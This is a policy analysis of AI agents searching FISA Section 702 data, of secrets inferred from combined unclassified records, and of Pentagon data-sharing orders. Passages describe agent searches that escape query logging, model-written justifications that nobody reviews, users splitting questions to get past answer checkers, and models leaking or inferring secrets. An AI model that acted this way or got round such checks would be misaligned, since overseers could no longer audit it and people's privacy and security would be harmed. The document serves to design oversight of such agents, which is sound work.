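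Separate agents seem better for routine questions, and extracts for the few answers that justify an officer's time. Both would work better if agencies wrote more of their reports for release, as Directive 403 already asks them to. Raising the chance that each source is releasable from 90 to 99 percent would raise the chance for a twenty-source answer from 12 to about 82 percent. But the collecting agency would bear the extra work and risk while others got much of the benefit, so it will probably write too few reports this way unless someone with authority orders it, as McChrystal did in Afghanistan.

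## FBI searches of data collected under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The FBI can search part of that collection for Americans by name. Congress writes the rules for these searches and a court reviews them every year, so the FBI cannot decide on its own how an AI agent may search the data. In the earlier cases, executive branch officials mostly decided who could read what.

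### How Americans' messages get in

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. Each year the Attorney General and the DNI ask the FISA court to approve the kinds of intelligence the agencies will collect, such as information on terrorism, and the procedures for handling it. The agencies then choose targets themselves, by phone number or email address, and American phone and internet companies must hand over the targets' communications. A target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have useful intelligence. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023.

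Some of these targets write to Americans. If a suspected smuggler in Turkey emails a shipping clerk in Baltimore, the government gets both sides of the exchange. In a fact sheet defending the program, Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says that information about an American enters the collection only when a target is talking to or about that person.

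The FBI, CIA, NSA and NCTC all receive raw messages, before anyone has applied the rules that protect information about Americans. The FBI receives them only for targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. These made up about 3 percent of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

The law regulates searching separately from collecting because the two can be aimed at different people. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, does not protect the smuggler in Turkey, so the government needs no warrant to collect his email. But the clerk is protected, and an investigator who types her name into the database is looking for information about her. ODNI points out that this kind of search, called a query in the law, collects nothing new. But it can use data collected on a foreigner to investigate an American. Since 2018, Congress has required separate procedures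 for queries, which the FISA court must also approve.

### What a search must satisfy

The FBI's procedures define a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw Section 702 information from an FBI system. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), anyone running a query must be looking for foreign intelligence and must have specific facts suggesting the search will find some. The search terms must also be narrow enough to avoid retrieving other material unnecessarily. Three calls between the clerk and the smuggler would probably justify a search for her name, but a wish to check her background, with no facts connecting her to the smuggler, would not.

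The rules are stricter for a "U.S. person query", which uses a term that identifies a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association. Under the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024, an FBI employee must write down the facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney before running it. The Justice Department must audit every one of these searches within 180 days. The act also bans searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, unless the FBI needs them to prevent death or serious injury or to meet its duty to preserve or disclose evidence in court cases.

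The FBI has so far allowed only attorneys to give this approval. Its leaders considered letting supervisors approve some searches but told the OIG they had decided against it for now.

The burden of proof is therefore the reverse of the one in Directive 501. An FBI investigator must justify a search for an American before running it, even though the FBI already holds the messages.

### Years of improper searches

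From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more searches that broke the rules. Many came from batch jobs, which run a list of terms under one justification, so a single bad decision could produce thousands of improper searches. In 2018 the FISA court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its employees applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

The FBI responded in 2019 by making users justify each search for an American before they saw the results, but it let them pick a reason from a menu. FBI employees continued to run searches without the facts that the standard requires, including searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. A FISA court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according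 to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Locke Step that favors a warrant requirement.

Some users did not know they were searching intercepted messages. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it. Witnesses told the OIG that the FBI had chosen this default so that investigators would not miss information that could prevent an attack. The choice was understandable given the FBI's experience with the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators, but it meant that a routine check could bring up an American's private email.

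In June and August 2021, the FBI changed the default in its two main search systems to exclude Section 702 data unless users chose to include it. It also began requiring an attorney's approval for batch jobs of 100 or more searches. That autumn, after the court questioned whether choosing a reason from a menu counted as a written justification, the FBI replaced the menu with a text box where users had to explain the facts in their own words.

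The number of searches for Americans then fell sharply. The FBI counts in twelve-month periods that end in November.

| Year ending in November | Distinct search terms for Americans | Changes to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year with the new default; top officials must approve sensitive searches from March |
| 2023 | 57,094 | In September the FBI removes FISA data from a tool that searched many databases at once |
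| 2024 | 5,518 | From April the law requires approval before every search for an American |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 act |

The 2022 figure comes from FBI statistics reported in a 2026 news article, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The other figures come from ODNI.

Older figures are not comparable with these because the FBI has changed how it counts searches. It used to count every search, including repeats, and by that method the total fell from about 3.4 million in 2021 to about 204,000 in 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. It now counts each distinct search term only once a year. Most of the apparent drop from 204,000 to 119,383 in accounts of 2022 therefore comes from the new counting method.

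Even the new count does not measure how many Americans the FBI searched for. One person may have ten identifiers, such as a passport number and several email addresses, and each counts separately. If a batch job has fifty terms and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all fifty.

The changes came too close together to measure how much each contributed. But the largest drop in the older count followed the new default and the batch rule, almost three years before Congress acted. Neither change required investigators to understand the legal standard better, and years of guidance had failed to improve their understanding.

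The OIG found that widespread improper searches had apparently stopped, and that most remaining violations were mistakes such as typos. It relied on the Justice Department's own audits and could examine only the first year under the 2024 act, so it declined to say that the problem was over. It also reported that the FBI's internal audit office had more than a dozen vacancies and was losing its status as a separate office.

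Fewer searches can also mean missed threats. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the OIG they were very worried that investigators were no longer running searches they should run. The 9/11 Commission saw that officials had an incentive not to share information, and FBI employees now have the same kind of incentive not to search. The OIG did not investigate why searches had declined, and the published statistics cannot show whether the searches that were not run would have found anything.

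### The warrant dispute

None of these rules requires the FBI to ask a judge before it searches for a particular American. Civil liberties groups and many members of both parties want the FBI to get a warrant or a similar order from the FISA court first. They argue that the government would need a judge's approval to read the Baltimore clerk's email directly, and should still need it when it collects her email by watching the man who wrote to her. The Brennan Center, which calls these "backdoor searches", cites the searches for the donors, protesters and members of Congress as evidence that the FBI cannot be trusted to police itself. Locke Step adds that an applicant for a warrant must swear to the facts, which gives investigators something to check later. The FBI's written justifications now partly serve that purpose, but nobody swears to them and no judge reads them before the search.

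Opponents of a warrant requirement reply that the search happened when the government collected the message, and that the government may read what it lawfully holds. CSIS's *Section 702* compares reading those messages to the FBI obtaining a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities in a fraud case, and notes that the FISA court has ruled four times that a query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The tax comparison is a weaker argument than the rulings, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government.

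The practical objection is stronger, because investigators often search early, to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, before they could show a judge probable cause. The person may also be a victim. In 2025 the FBI used 786 terms mainly to protect the Americans it was searching for. An ordinary FISA order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a victim of foreign hackers would not meet that standard. An exception for people who consent would cover some of these cases, though the FBI would have to contact them before it knew how serious the threat was. The FBI also used 3,934 terms for people who were targets or subjects of its investigations. A judge's approval would matter more to them, because they may end up in court.

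One federal trial court has sided with the reformers. In 2019 an appeals court held in *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a criminal case from Brooklyn, that querying the data is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it, and sent the case back. In February 2025 the trial judge ruled that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for a US resident's messages without a warrant, but she declined to suppress the evidence. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes her court as the first to find that such searches need a warrant. The case is now before the appeals court again, and the ruling has not changed how the FBI works nationwide.

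In 2024 an amendment to add a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

### A law that has lapsed but still operates

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The House had passed a bill to renew it until April 2029. The bill would have required attorneys to approve FBI searches for Americans and ODNI to review those searches every month, but it would not have required a warrant. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the Senate refused to take up the bill by 52 votes to 47. The House had attached to it an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. On June 11 the House rejected a further short extension.

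Collection has continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the FISA court had already issued remain in effect until they expire, along with the search rules and the court's oversight. The court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, which the Brennan Center calculates will end on March 17, 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection but warned that companies might stop cooperating.

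If that approval expires and nothing replaces it, the government will generally need a separate order, based on probable cause, for each target of electronic surveillance. It had such orders for an estimated 606 targets in 2025, so it could not get them for anywhere near 350,000.

The Attorney General, Clayton and the director of the CIA asked Congress to act by December 9. Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, which negotiators were still working on in early December. Supporters had reason to hurry because the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, said Congress would pass "a very different 702" in the new year.

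### What counts as a query when an agent searches

EPIC (2026), a privacy group that campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the government wants to use AI on information about Americans from Section 702 collection and commercial data brokers. The main changes in the House bill concerned who approves and reviews a search. They left open how the rules apply when software chooses the search terms.

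Suppose an investigator asks an AI agent whether a foreign hacking group has contacted an engineer at an American power company. The agent searches for the engineer's name, a second spelling, two phone numbers and three email addresses. One message it finds mentions a colleague, so it searches for her name and number too. The investigator has asked one question, but the FBI would count nine queries, and each has to meet the standard.

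An attorney could approve the seven search terms for the engineer in advance if the investigator listed them, but not the two for his colleague, because nobody knew about her yet. The facts that justify searching for the engineer may not justify searching for his colleague, so the agent should stop and ask before searching for her.

The FBI's closest current equivalent to searches by an AI agent is the batch job, which runs many searches together. Since 2024, an attorney has had to approve every batch, whatever its size. The attorney reviews a finished list, but an AI agent adds searches as it reads. Approving in advance any search the agent judged useful would repeat the mistake behind many past violations, in which one general reason was used to justify searches for a long list of people.

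Approving each term separately is safer but slow. If every term the FBI used in 2025 had become nine, the total would have been about 67,000, more than in 2023, with investigators asking no more questions than they did. At a hypothetical ten minutes per audit, the work would grow from about 1,200 hours a year to about 11,000, or from less than one full-time auditor to about six. Software could check spelling and missing fields, but a person would still have to judge whether the facts justified the search.

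The published count could also miss a great deal of agent activity. According to an FBI letter quoted in The Record, a search that finds nothing at first may find something later, because new messages keep arriving. That is a good reason to have an agent repeat a search every night, but the annual statistics would count 365 nightly searches for the same email address as one.

#### Who writes the justification

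The FBI's procedures require the person conducting a query to have a proper purpose and a factual basis for it. That person is clearly the investigator if an investigator chooses the search term, but if an AI agent picks a term identifying an American from something it has just read, there may be no person who had any reason to search for that American until the results appeared.

A language model could easily write the required explanation, and it would probably read better than most of those that investigators type. The court objected to the menu of stock phrases because choosing one did little to show why a particular search met the standard. A fluent paragraph that nobody has thought about shows no more, and auditors would find it harder to spot than a stock phrase. An agent might usefully gather the facts and cite the documents they came from, but the investigator should have to decide,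 before the search runs, whether those facts meet the standard.

#### Searching by another name

An investigator can also find an American's messages without typing the American's name into the main search box. A search for the Turkish smuggler is not a U.S. person query, but the investigator could filter the results to show only the smuggler's exchanges with the Baltimore clerk. He would then see the same messages that a search for her would have found.

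The FBI has already failed to track queries generated by ordinary software. The OIG reported that they came from an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main system for searching Section 702 data. By calling them "queries", the OIG implied that filtering can count as searching. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that the true number of searches may be much higher than the published one because the FBI failed to track them all. This makes it harder to be sure how far searches have fallen, although the filter alone does not show that they did not fall.

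An AI agent makes it harder to tell what counts as a query. Once the agent has loaded the smuggler's messages, the investigator can ask it what the clerk knew about the cargo. The agent might answer from text it already has, without retrieving anything from an FBI system, and so arguably without running a query as the procedures define it. The investigator could also ask which Americans seem to be helping the smuggler, a question that contains no name, number or address. If the FBI had trained a model on the messages, the model would answer a question about the clerk without accessing the database, and there might be no search to log.

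A better rule would classify an instruction by what it does. An instruction that selects information because it concerns a particular American, or that asks the software to find Americans, should count as a U.S. person query, whether it is labeled a search, a filter or a chat. An investigator who happens to notice the clerk while reading the smuggler's mail has not run a query, and an agent that mentions her in a general summary of his mail should probably not count as running one either. But the FBI would have to log the questions people ask the agent as well as the terms the agent sends to the database.

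The 2021 change of default also suggests that an AI agent should not have access to Section 702 data until the investigator chooses to include it for a particular question. An agent with broad access that searches every available database for every question would restore the old default, which led employees to search intercepted messages by accident.

The FBI could adopt any of these rules itself, but it would need the court's agreement to adopt looser ones. In February 2025 the FISA court refused to approve a new program to collect data on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's rules for searching and handling the data did not fully reflect the stricter legal test for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the program in April. The court could make similar demands about AI agents, but it depends on the Justice Department to report violations,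 and the department cannot report searches that the FBI's systems never recorded.

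## When harmless facts combine into a secret

An AI agent can follow every access rule and still tell its user a secret. Suppose a supply clerk on an unclassified military network asks an agent why truck parts for one battalion are late. The agent finds canceled leave, an order for desert tires, a block of hotel rooms near a foreign port and a request for interpreters. It replies that the battalion is leaving for that country in March and that the depot has probably sent the parts ahead. The clerk is allowed to read all of those records, and none of them is classified, but the deployment is secret.

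The government can classify a collection of unclassified facts that together reveal a secret, a practice called classification by compilation. The military has many unclassified documents that could be combined in this way. According to Fortune (2026), the vast majority of military work is unclassified and consists of routine but document-heavy tasks in human resources, logistics and contracting.

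### The rule on compilations

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation that "reveals an additional association or relationship" if that relationship meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.

| Condition | The clerk's case |
|---|---|
| Each item is unclassified | Met |
| Together the items reveal an additional relationship | Met, because they link one battalion to a place and a month |
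| No single item already reveals it | Met, unless the hotel booking mentions the deployment |
| The government owns, produced or controls the information | Met |
| It concerns a subject on the order's list | Met, because the list includes military plans |
| An authorized official finds that disclosure would do damage that the official can describe | Not met yet, because no such official has seen the answer |

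The second condition excludes collections that only save a reader effort. A base telephone directory is more convenient than a thousand business cards, but it reveals no new relationship unless it shows, for example, that an unannounced office employs a hundred Korean linguists. The last condition also limits the rule, because the order tells officials not to classify information if there is significant doubt about the need.

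Neither the clerk nor the agent can classify the agent's answer. Under the order, an employee who produces information that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This works if employees rarely produce such information and recognize it when they do, but a clerk who only wanted to know about truck parts may not realize that the answer reveals a secret.

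The order appears to still be in force. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, a guide to the government's power to withhold classified records, called it the current governing order in January 2025. The office that oversees classification across the government still had the Obama administration's text on its website that June. The order may have changed since then.

### The mosaic argument in court

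Judges accepted the reasoning behind the rule long before AI agents existed. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a case about NSA surveillance of opponents of the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". It reasoned that a foreign service could fit together thousands of harmless-looking pieces of information to reveal something hidden.

The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). A lawyer and a doctor had used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for government records, to request the names of the institutions and researchers behind MKULTRA. This CIA program of the 1950s and 1960s studied how to control human behavior. The public had good reason to want the names, because some researchers had given dangerous drugs to people who did not know they were part of an experiment. The Court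 let the CIA withhold the researchers' names as intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because a foreign service might use them to identify the researchers.

*Sims* rested on a law protecting intelligence sources, so it did not interpret the compilation rule. But the Supreme Court told judges to give great deference to the agency's view of which small details matter, and agencies later used the mosaic argument in many FOIA cases.

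Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, made the first detailed study of the argument. He found agencies had asserted it more aggressively after September 11. He considered the argument "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it in ways that were "unfalsifiable" and "susceptible to abuse and overbreadth". He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

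The claims are hard to disprove. A judge who doubts that a hotel bill would help an enemy needs to know which other pieces the enemy has, and the agency can reply that it does not know or cannot say. If the agency withholds the bill and nothing bad happens, it can credit the withholding. Since almost any fact could complete some mosaic, the argument on its own gives no reason to release anything. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) says that nobody disputes the theory as a statement of fact, but that lawyers usually use it to argue for a course of action.

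The argument can also restrain the government. Just Security notes that Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported versions of it in opinions on police surveillance, where they considered how long the monitoring lasted and how much information it gathered. A month of car trips may reveal a driver's religion and illnesses, even if each trip reveals little.

### Gorman's cables and Strava's runners

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, encountered the mosaic argument when he used public sources to map the fiber-optic cables that carry American communications and the businesses that depended on them. The Washington Post reported in July 2003 that a user could click on a bank in Manhattan and see which lines served it. Officials and executives who saw the map were alarmed. Richard Clarke, who had recently been the White House's cybersecurity adviser, thought Gorman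 should get his grade and then burn the dissertation, and the detailed maps were not published.

The government would have struggled to classify the map, because the order covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. Keeping the map private therefore depended on the cooperation of Gorman and his university. He gave up part of the value of his research, mainly to the benefit of the companies whose cables he had mapped. Those companies also lost something, because although a saboteur could use the map to choose where to cut, a bank could use it to discover that its main line and its backup run through the same tunnel.

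In 2015 Ramakrishnan Durairajan and colleagues published a map of the country's long-distance fiber lines, also based on public records, and a Department of Homeland Security program helped distribute the data. Their map did not show which businesses each line served, so it may have been right both to withhold the first map and to distribute this one. But as with the difficulty Pozen raised, nobody can say what withholding the first map prevented.

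In November 2017 Strava, which makes an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, published a world map of more than a billion activities recorded by its customers. The routes merged into a glow in big cities, but in parts of Syria and Afghanistan, where few local people used the app, they traced the outlines and internal paths of military bases. Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed this out on Twitter in January 2018.

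A stranger can learn very little from one soldier's run around an unnamed loop, but many runs together show where the fence is and which roads people use. The executive order didn't help here either, because a private company held the data. The Pentagon could only stop its own people from supplying more, and in August 2018 it barred personnel in operational areas from using the location functions of phones, watches and apps unless a commander made an exception.

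Strava decided what to publish, but the people on the bases bore the risk. How much the map added to that risk is unclear. Anyone with satellite photographs could already see many of the bases, so the map mainly revealed how people moved inside and around them.

### More pairs than anyone can check

Gorman's and Strava's maps were at least visible to the people they worried. If an agent combines records in a single answer to a single user, nobody else may ever see the result. A security officer might therefore prefer to look for dangerous combinations before letting an agent into a library of records. The simplest combination is a pair, and *n* records contain

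*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

pairs. A thousand records contain 499,500. At one minute per pair, checking them would take one person about four working years. A million records contain about 500 billion pairs, which would take more than four million working years.

Pairs are also easier than larger combinations. The agent's answer to the clerk combined four records, and a thousand records contain about 41 billion sets of four.

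Nearly all of these combinations are worthless, and software could discard those whose records share no name, place or date. But if only one pair in a billion revealed a secret (an invented figure), a million records would still contain about 500 such pairs. The officer has to find all of them, as well as any records that reveal a secret only when combined with a fact from a newspaper. The agent follows one lead to the next instead of checking every combination, and it can cause a problem by coming across just one dangerous combination.

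Harmless facts can still combine into a secret when every document is marked correctly, even if software does the marking, as it may in the pilot described in Lawrence (2026), *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. Faster declassification would also make more of these facts available.

### What language models can infer

The best public evidence on how well language models combine clues comes from experiments with personal or invented data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues (2026) tried to match anonymous online accounts to their owners. One test used members of a technology forum who had linked their accounts to professional profiles. These links gave the researchers the right answers, and they removed the obvious identifiers to hide the answers from the software. Language models then extracted clues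 from the posts, searched for likely candidates and compared the best ones. Across the tests, the method matched up to 68 percent of accounts when it was tuned so that nine out of ten matches were right. The best method without language models matched almost none.

People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to identify than people who try to hide. An error rate of one in ten also matters in intelligence work, where a wrong match could make an innocent person a suspect. Still, the clues had been public for years, and the main change was that software could now do the tedious part of matching them to people.

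*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested a situation closer to an agency with many agents. In its invented scenarios, no single agent gave away the sensitive fact, but an adversary with some background knowledge could infer it from several agents' answers. When the agents only reasoned step by step before answering, they blocked about 39 percent of the dangerous requests. When they also considered what the questioner might be trying to learn, they blocked up to 97 percent but did worse on harmless requests. The best balance came when the agents pooled what they had already revealed and voted on whether to answer.

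The researchers knew the secrets in those scenarios, so they could tell which requests were dangerous. An agency's agents would often face combinations that nobody had thought of. None of these experiments used military records, so they show that the ability exists but not how often it would expose a real secret.

Language models could make mosaic claims easier to test. If an agency says that releasing a document would expose a secret, a cleared team could give a model the public record twice, once with the document and once without it. If the model finds the secret both times, withholding the document protects little. If it finds the secret only with the document, the agency has evidence for its claim. If it fails both times, the claim looks weaker, but the test doesn't disprove it because a foreign intelligence service may have information that the team lacks. A judge would still learn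 more from the test than from an official's assurance.

### Where to stop the secret

An agency that wants to keep the clerk from learning about the deployment could check the agent's answers, limit what the agent may combine, or run the agent on a network cleared for the most sensitive answer it might produce.

Checking the agent's answers interferes least with its work. A second program could compare each answer with the agency's classification guides, which list what officials have decided to protect. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) describes a related technique from privacy research, in which a model shows step by step how scattered clues together reveal a personal detail. A reviewer could use those steps to see which clue to remove and leave the rest of the answer intact.

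But the checking program needs access to the secrets. A guide that mentions the battalion's deployment is probably classified too, so the program would have to run on a secret network while the clerk works on an unclassified one. By the time the program blocked the answer, the agent would already have written the secret on the unclassified network. The clerk could also ask four narrower questions, get four harmless answers and combine them himself.

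Even a refusal can reveal something. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five leading models a secret word and asked them to write a story without revealing it. The word never appeared, but a second model choosing between two options identified the secret up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers told the writing models to hide the word more actively, they avoided its subject so thoroughly that the second model did worse than chance. Someone who knew about this pattern could then beat chance by picking the option the second model rejected.

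Holtzman and West found no leak in short jokes, because the models told one of a few stock jokes whatever the secret was. An agent that fills in a form with fixed choices may therefore reveal less than one that writes freely. But the models in the experiment were given the secret word directly, and a secret inferred from records might leak differently.

A checker also has to be very accurate. Suppose that agents in one department give 10,000 answers a day and one in a thousand reveals a secret. A checker that stops 97 percent of those would still let through about 110 a year. If it also stopped 5 percent of the harmless answers, it would block about 500 of them a day.

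Limiting what an agent may combine avoids some of these problems, because the agent never reaches the dangerous conclusion. It also makes review manageable. Officials cannot check 500 billion pairs of records, but if they sort the records into 40 categories, they have only 780 pairs of categories to check. They might decide that an agent may use leave records or travel bookings in one task, but not both. In 1989, David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a similar rule for financial firms, under which a consultant who has read one company's files may not open a competitor's.

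The limit must apply to the user as well as to each agent. Otherwise the clerk can ask one agent about leave and another about hotels, and combine the answers. The limit will also block some useful combinations. If the parts are late because half the depot's staff is on leave, an agent that can't combine leave records with shipping records won't find the cause of the delay.

The agency can keep those combinations available by running the agent at the highest classification level. It copies the unclassified records to a secret or top secret network and runs the agent there, and officials treat each answer as classified until someone reviews it. If the agent infers a deployment, the secret is already on a network built to hold it.

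But the clerk has no account on that network. He must wait for a reviewer to release an answer about truck parts, and an allied officer would then need a separate decision on whether it can be shared with allies. Reviewers will be tempted to leave answers at the high level, because they have the same incentive to withhold that the 9/11 Commission described. This arrangement also gives the agent access to real secrets, so it has more to combine.

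| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each answer | The agent can use everything | The checker must know the secrets, and users can split their questions | People whose secrets get through |
| Limit combinations | The agent does not reach the secret | It also misses useful connections | Users with open-ended questions |
| Run the agent at the highest level | Inferences stay on a protected network | Answers come down slowly or not at all | Users without a high clearance |

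Limits by category seem best for routine work on unclassified networks, where most questions need only a few kinds of record. Open-ended investigations belong on a higher network with cleared users. Checking answers is worth adding on both networks, but relying on checks alone would require anticipating every secret a reader might infer.

### A model trained on classified data

All three remedies assume that the secrets stay outside the model, in records that an administrator can move or lock. But in March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would combine a copy of a model with classified data in an accredited data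 center. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees with a clearance would see it only in rare cases.

Until then, models on classified networks had processed classified data but had not been trained on it. Commercial models do run on those networks, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, but it is unclear whether the training plan has gone ahead. By contrast, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT for unclassified work does not use its users' data for training, according to Fortune.

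The benefit could be substantial. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model might answer more accurately about a situation that resembles a past event the public never learned of. Training can also teach a model skills it cannot easily pick up from a few documents, such as recognizing a missile launcher under camouflage netting.

The drawback is that the model itself becomes the compilation. Training adjusts billions of numbers in response to all the documents together, so no part of the model corresponds to a particular report. The Obama administration's order requires anyone who writes a document from classified sources to list them, carry their markings forward and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. If these rules were applied to a model, the whole model would carry the strictest marking of any file in its training data.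 An administrator can delete a report from a library the day its source comes under threat, but reliably removing it from a model may require retraining the model.

A model can also learn a fact that none of its training documents states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city identified only by a number. The best models could then identify the city as Paris without being shown the distances again. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated facts. But a model trained on thousands of reports of troop movements might learn the location of a hidden headquarters in the same way, and a security officer who read every report would not find that location in any of them.

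Raymond's warning about compartments applies directly to such a model. *Pentagon ide korak dalje*, a Bosnian news report from Mondo, gives the view of Aalok Mehta, a former head of AI policy at Google and OpenAI. Because the models would run in closed systems, he is less worried about a leak to the public than about a leak to employees without the right clearance.

That problem is hard to fix with permissions. If engineers train one model on files from ten compartments, only people approved for all ten can safely use it, and there may be very few of them. Training a separate model for every possible set of approvals would take 1,023 models. The retrieval systems that German describes avoid this, because one model can serve users with different permissions. Training is easier to defend when everyone who will use the model may already see all the training data, or when it teaches a skill, such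 as reading satellite images, from files that don't contain informants' names.

According to The Decoder, the Pentagon plans to first test how well the models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. That would help officials estimate the gain from training, *p* × *B* in the earlier test, but it would help little in estimating the risk of leaks, *q* × *L*, because commercial images contain no secrets. Engineers could measure that risk by planting invented secrets in the training data and having people who are not supposed to know them try to extract them.

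## The Pentagon's 2026 orders to open data to AI

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to open its data to the people who build and use AI for it. His memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its new AI strategy, set up seven projects. One was to develop agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles, another was to develop agents for office work, and a third was to give all three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models, at every classification level. All of this needs data, and Hegseth made the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) responsible for getting it. The abbreviation also refers to the official who runs the office.

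Three days later, Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth complained that too much military data was "stranded" in separate programs and databases, where operators and engineers could not see it. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said. The 9/11 Commission had made much the same argument about intelligence reports in order to help investigators, but Hegseth also wanted to help software developers.

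### Seven days to justify a refusal

The memorandum authorizes the CDAO to "direct release" of any Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. An office that denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, within seven days. He then resolves the problem or takes it to the Deputy Secretary.

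Suppose an Army office keeps repair records for helicopters, and the CDAO wants them for an agent that predicts parts shortages. Previously, the CDAO would have had to persuade the office or find a senior official willing to intervene. Now the CDAO only has to state a purpose, and the office must justify any refusal to hand them over. Directive 501 had already shifted the burden of proof this way for intelligence, but it gave the owner of the information more protection.

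| | Directive 501 (2009) | Hegseth's memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An intelligence employee with an assigned task | The CDAO, for cleared users with a valid purpose |
| Time to justify a refusal | Ten business days | Seven days |
| Grounds for refusing | The risk significantly outweighs the need, shown with specific facts | None stated, apart from "security guidelines" |
| Who hears the dispute | Review boards from both agencies, then the DNI | The under secretary for research and engineering, then the Deputy Secretary |

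The last row probably matters most. Michael is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists the CDAO among the organizations he leads. The first person to judge a refusal is therefore the requester's superior, who also receives monthly reports on how fast the AI projects are moving. The WMD Commission distrusted the collecting agency as an interested party, but Hegseth's procedure gives the first decision to the requester's side, which is also an interested party. The Deputy Secretary is the first official in the chain who is responsible for both sides.

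The deadline also favors release. In a hypothetical office, two people who each need half a day to properly justify a refusal in writing can justify 20 refusals a week. If the CDAO sends 100 requests that week, the office has to grant at least 80, whatever their merits, or miss the deadline. The memorandum does not specify what happens to a request if the owner misses the deadline.

Need to know still applies to classified information after Hegseth's orders, because an executive order requires it and a cabinet secretary cannot overrule the President. But a valid purpose is easier to show than a need for "specific classified information". For example, predicting shortages is a valid purpose that could cover every repair record the Army owns, although the agent may need only the records for three types of helicopter. A careful CDAO would check both that the agent has a valid purpose and that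 it needs the specific records it requests.

The CDAO's new power also covers only the Pentagon's own data. In the freighter case, the CDAO could give an agent access to the Navy's shipping records, but the banking inquiry belongs to the Treasury, so the analyst would still have to write to the Treasury's steward and wait for a reply.

### The Data Decrees

Hegseth also told the CDAO to enforce the "DoD Data Decrees", five rules that the Deputy Secretary had issued in May 2021. The Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021) sets them out, and in plain language they require Pentagon offices to:

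1. Share data as widely as possible, because all of it belongs to the whole department.
2. List their data in a common catalog, with instructions for connecting to it.
3. Provide automated interfaces through which other programs can request the data.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Protect data with secure authentication, access management, encryption and monitoring.

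An agent needs an automated interface most. If a person has to export and email a spreadsheet, the agent can use only that spreadsheet. Through an interface, it can request a million records without anyone exporting them. This makes access management, in the fifth decree, much more important than when people exported the files. An owner who wants to restrict an agent can cite that decree, just as the CDAO can cite the first.

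The 2021 memorandum already gave the Pentagon's chief data officer access to all of the department's data, but when offices disagreed about sharing, the officer could only "facilitate" a decision. Hegseth gave the officer the power to order a release, and he set a deadline for objecting to it.

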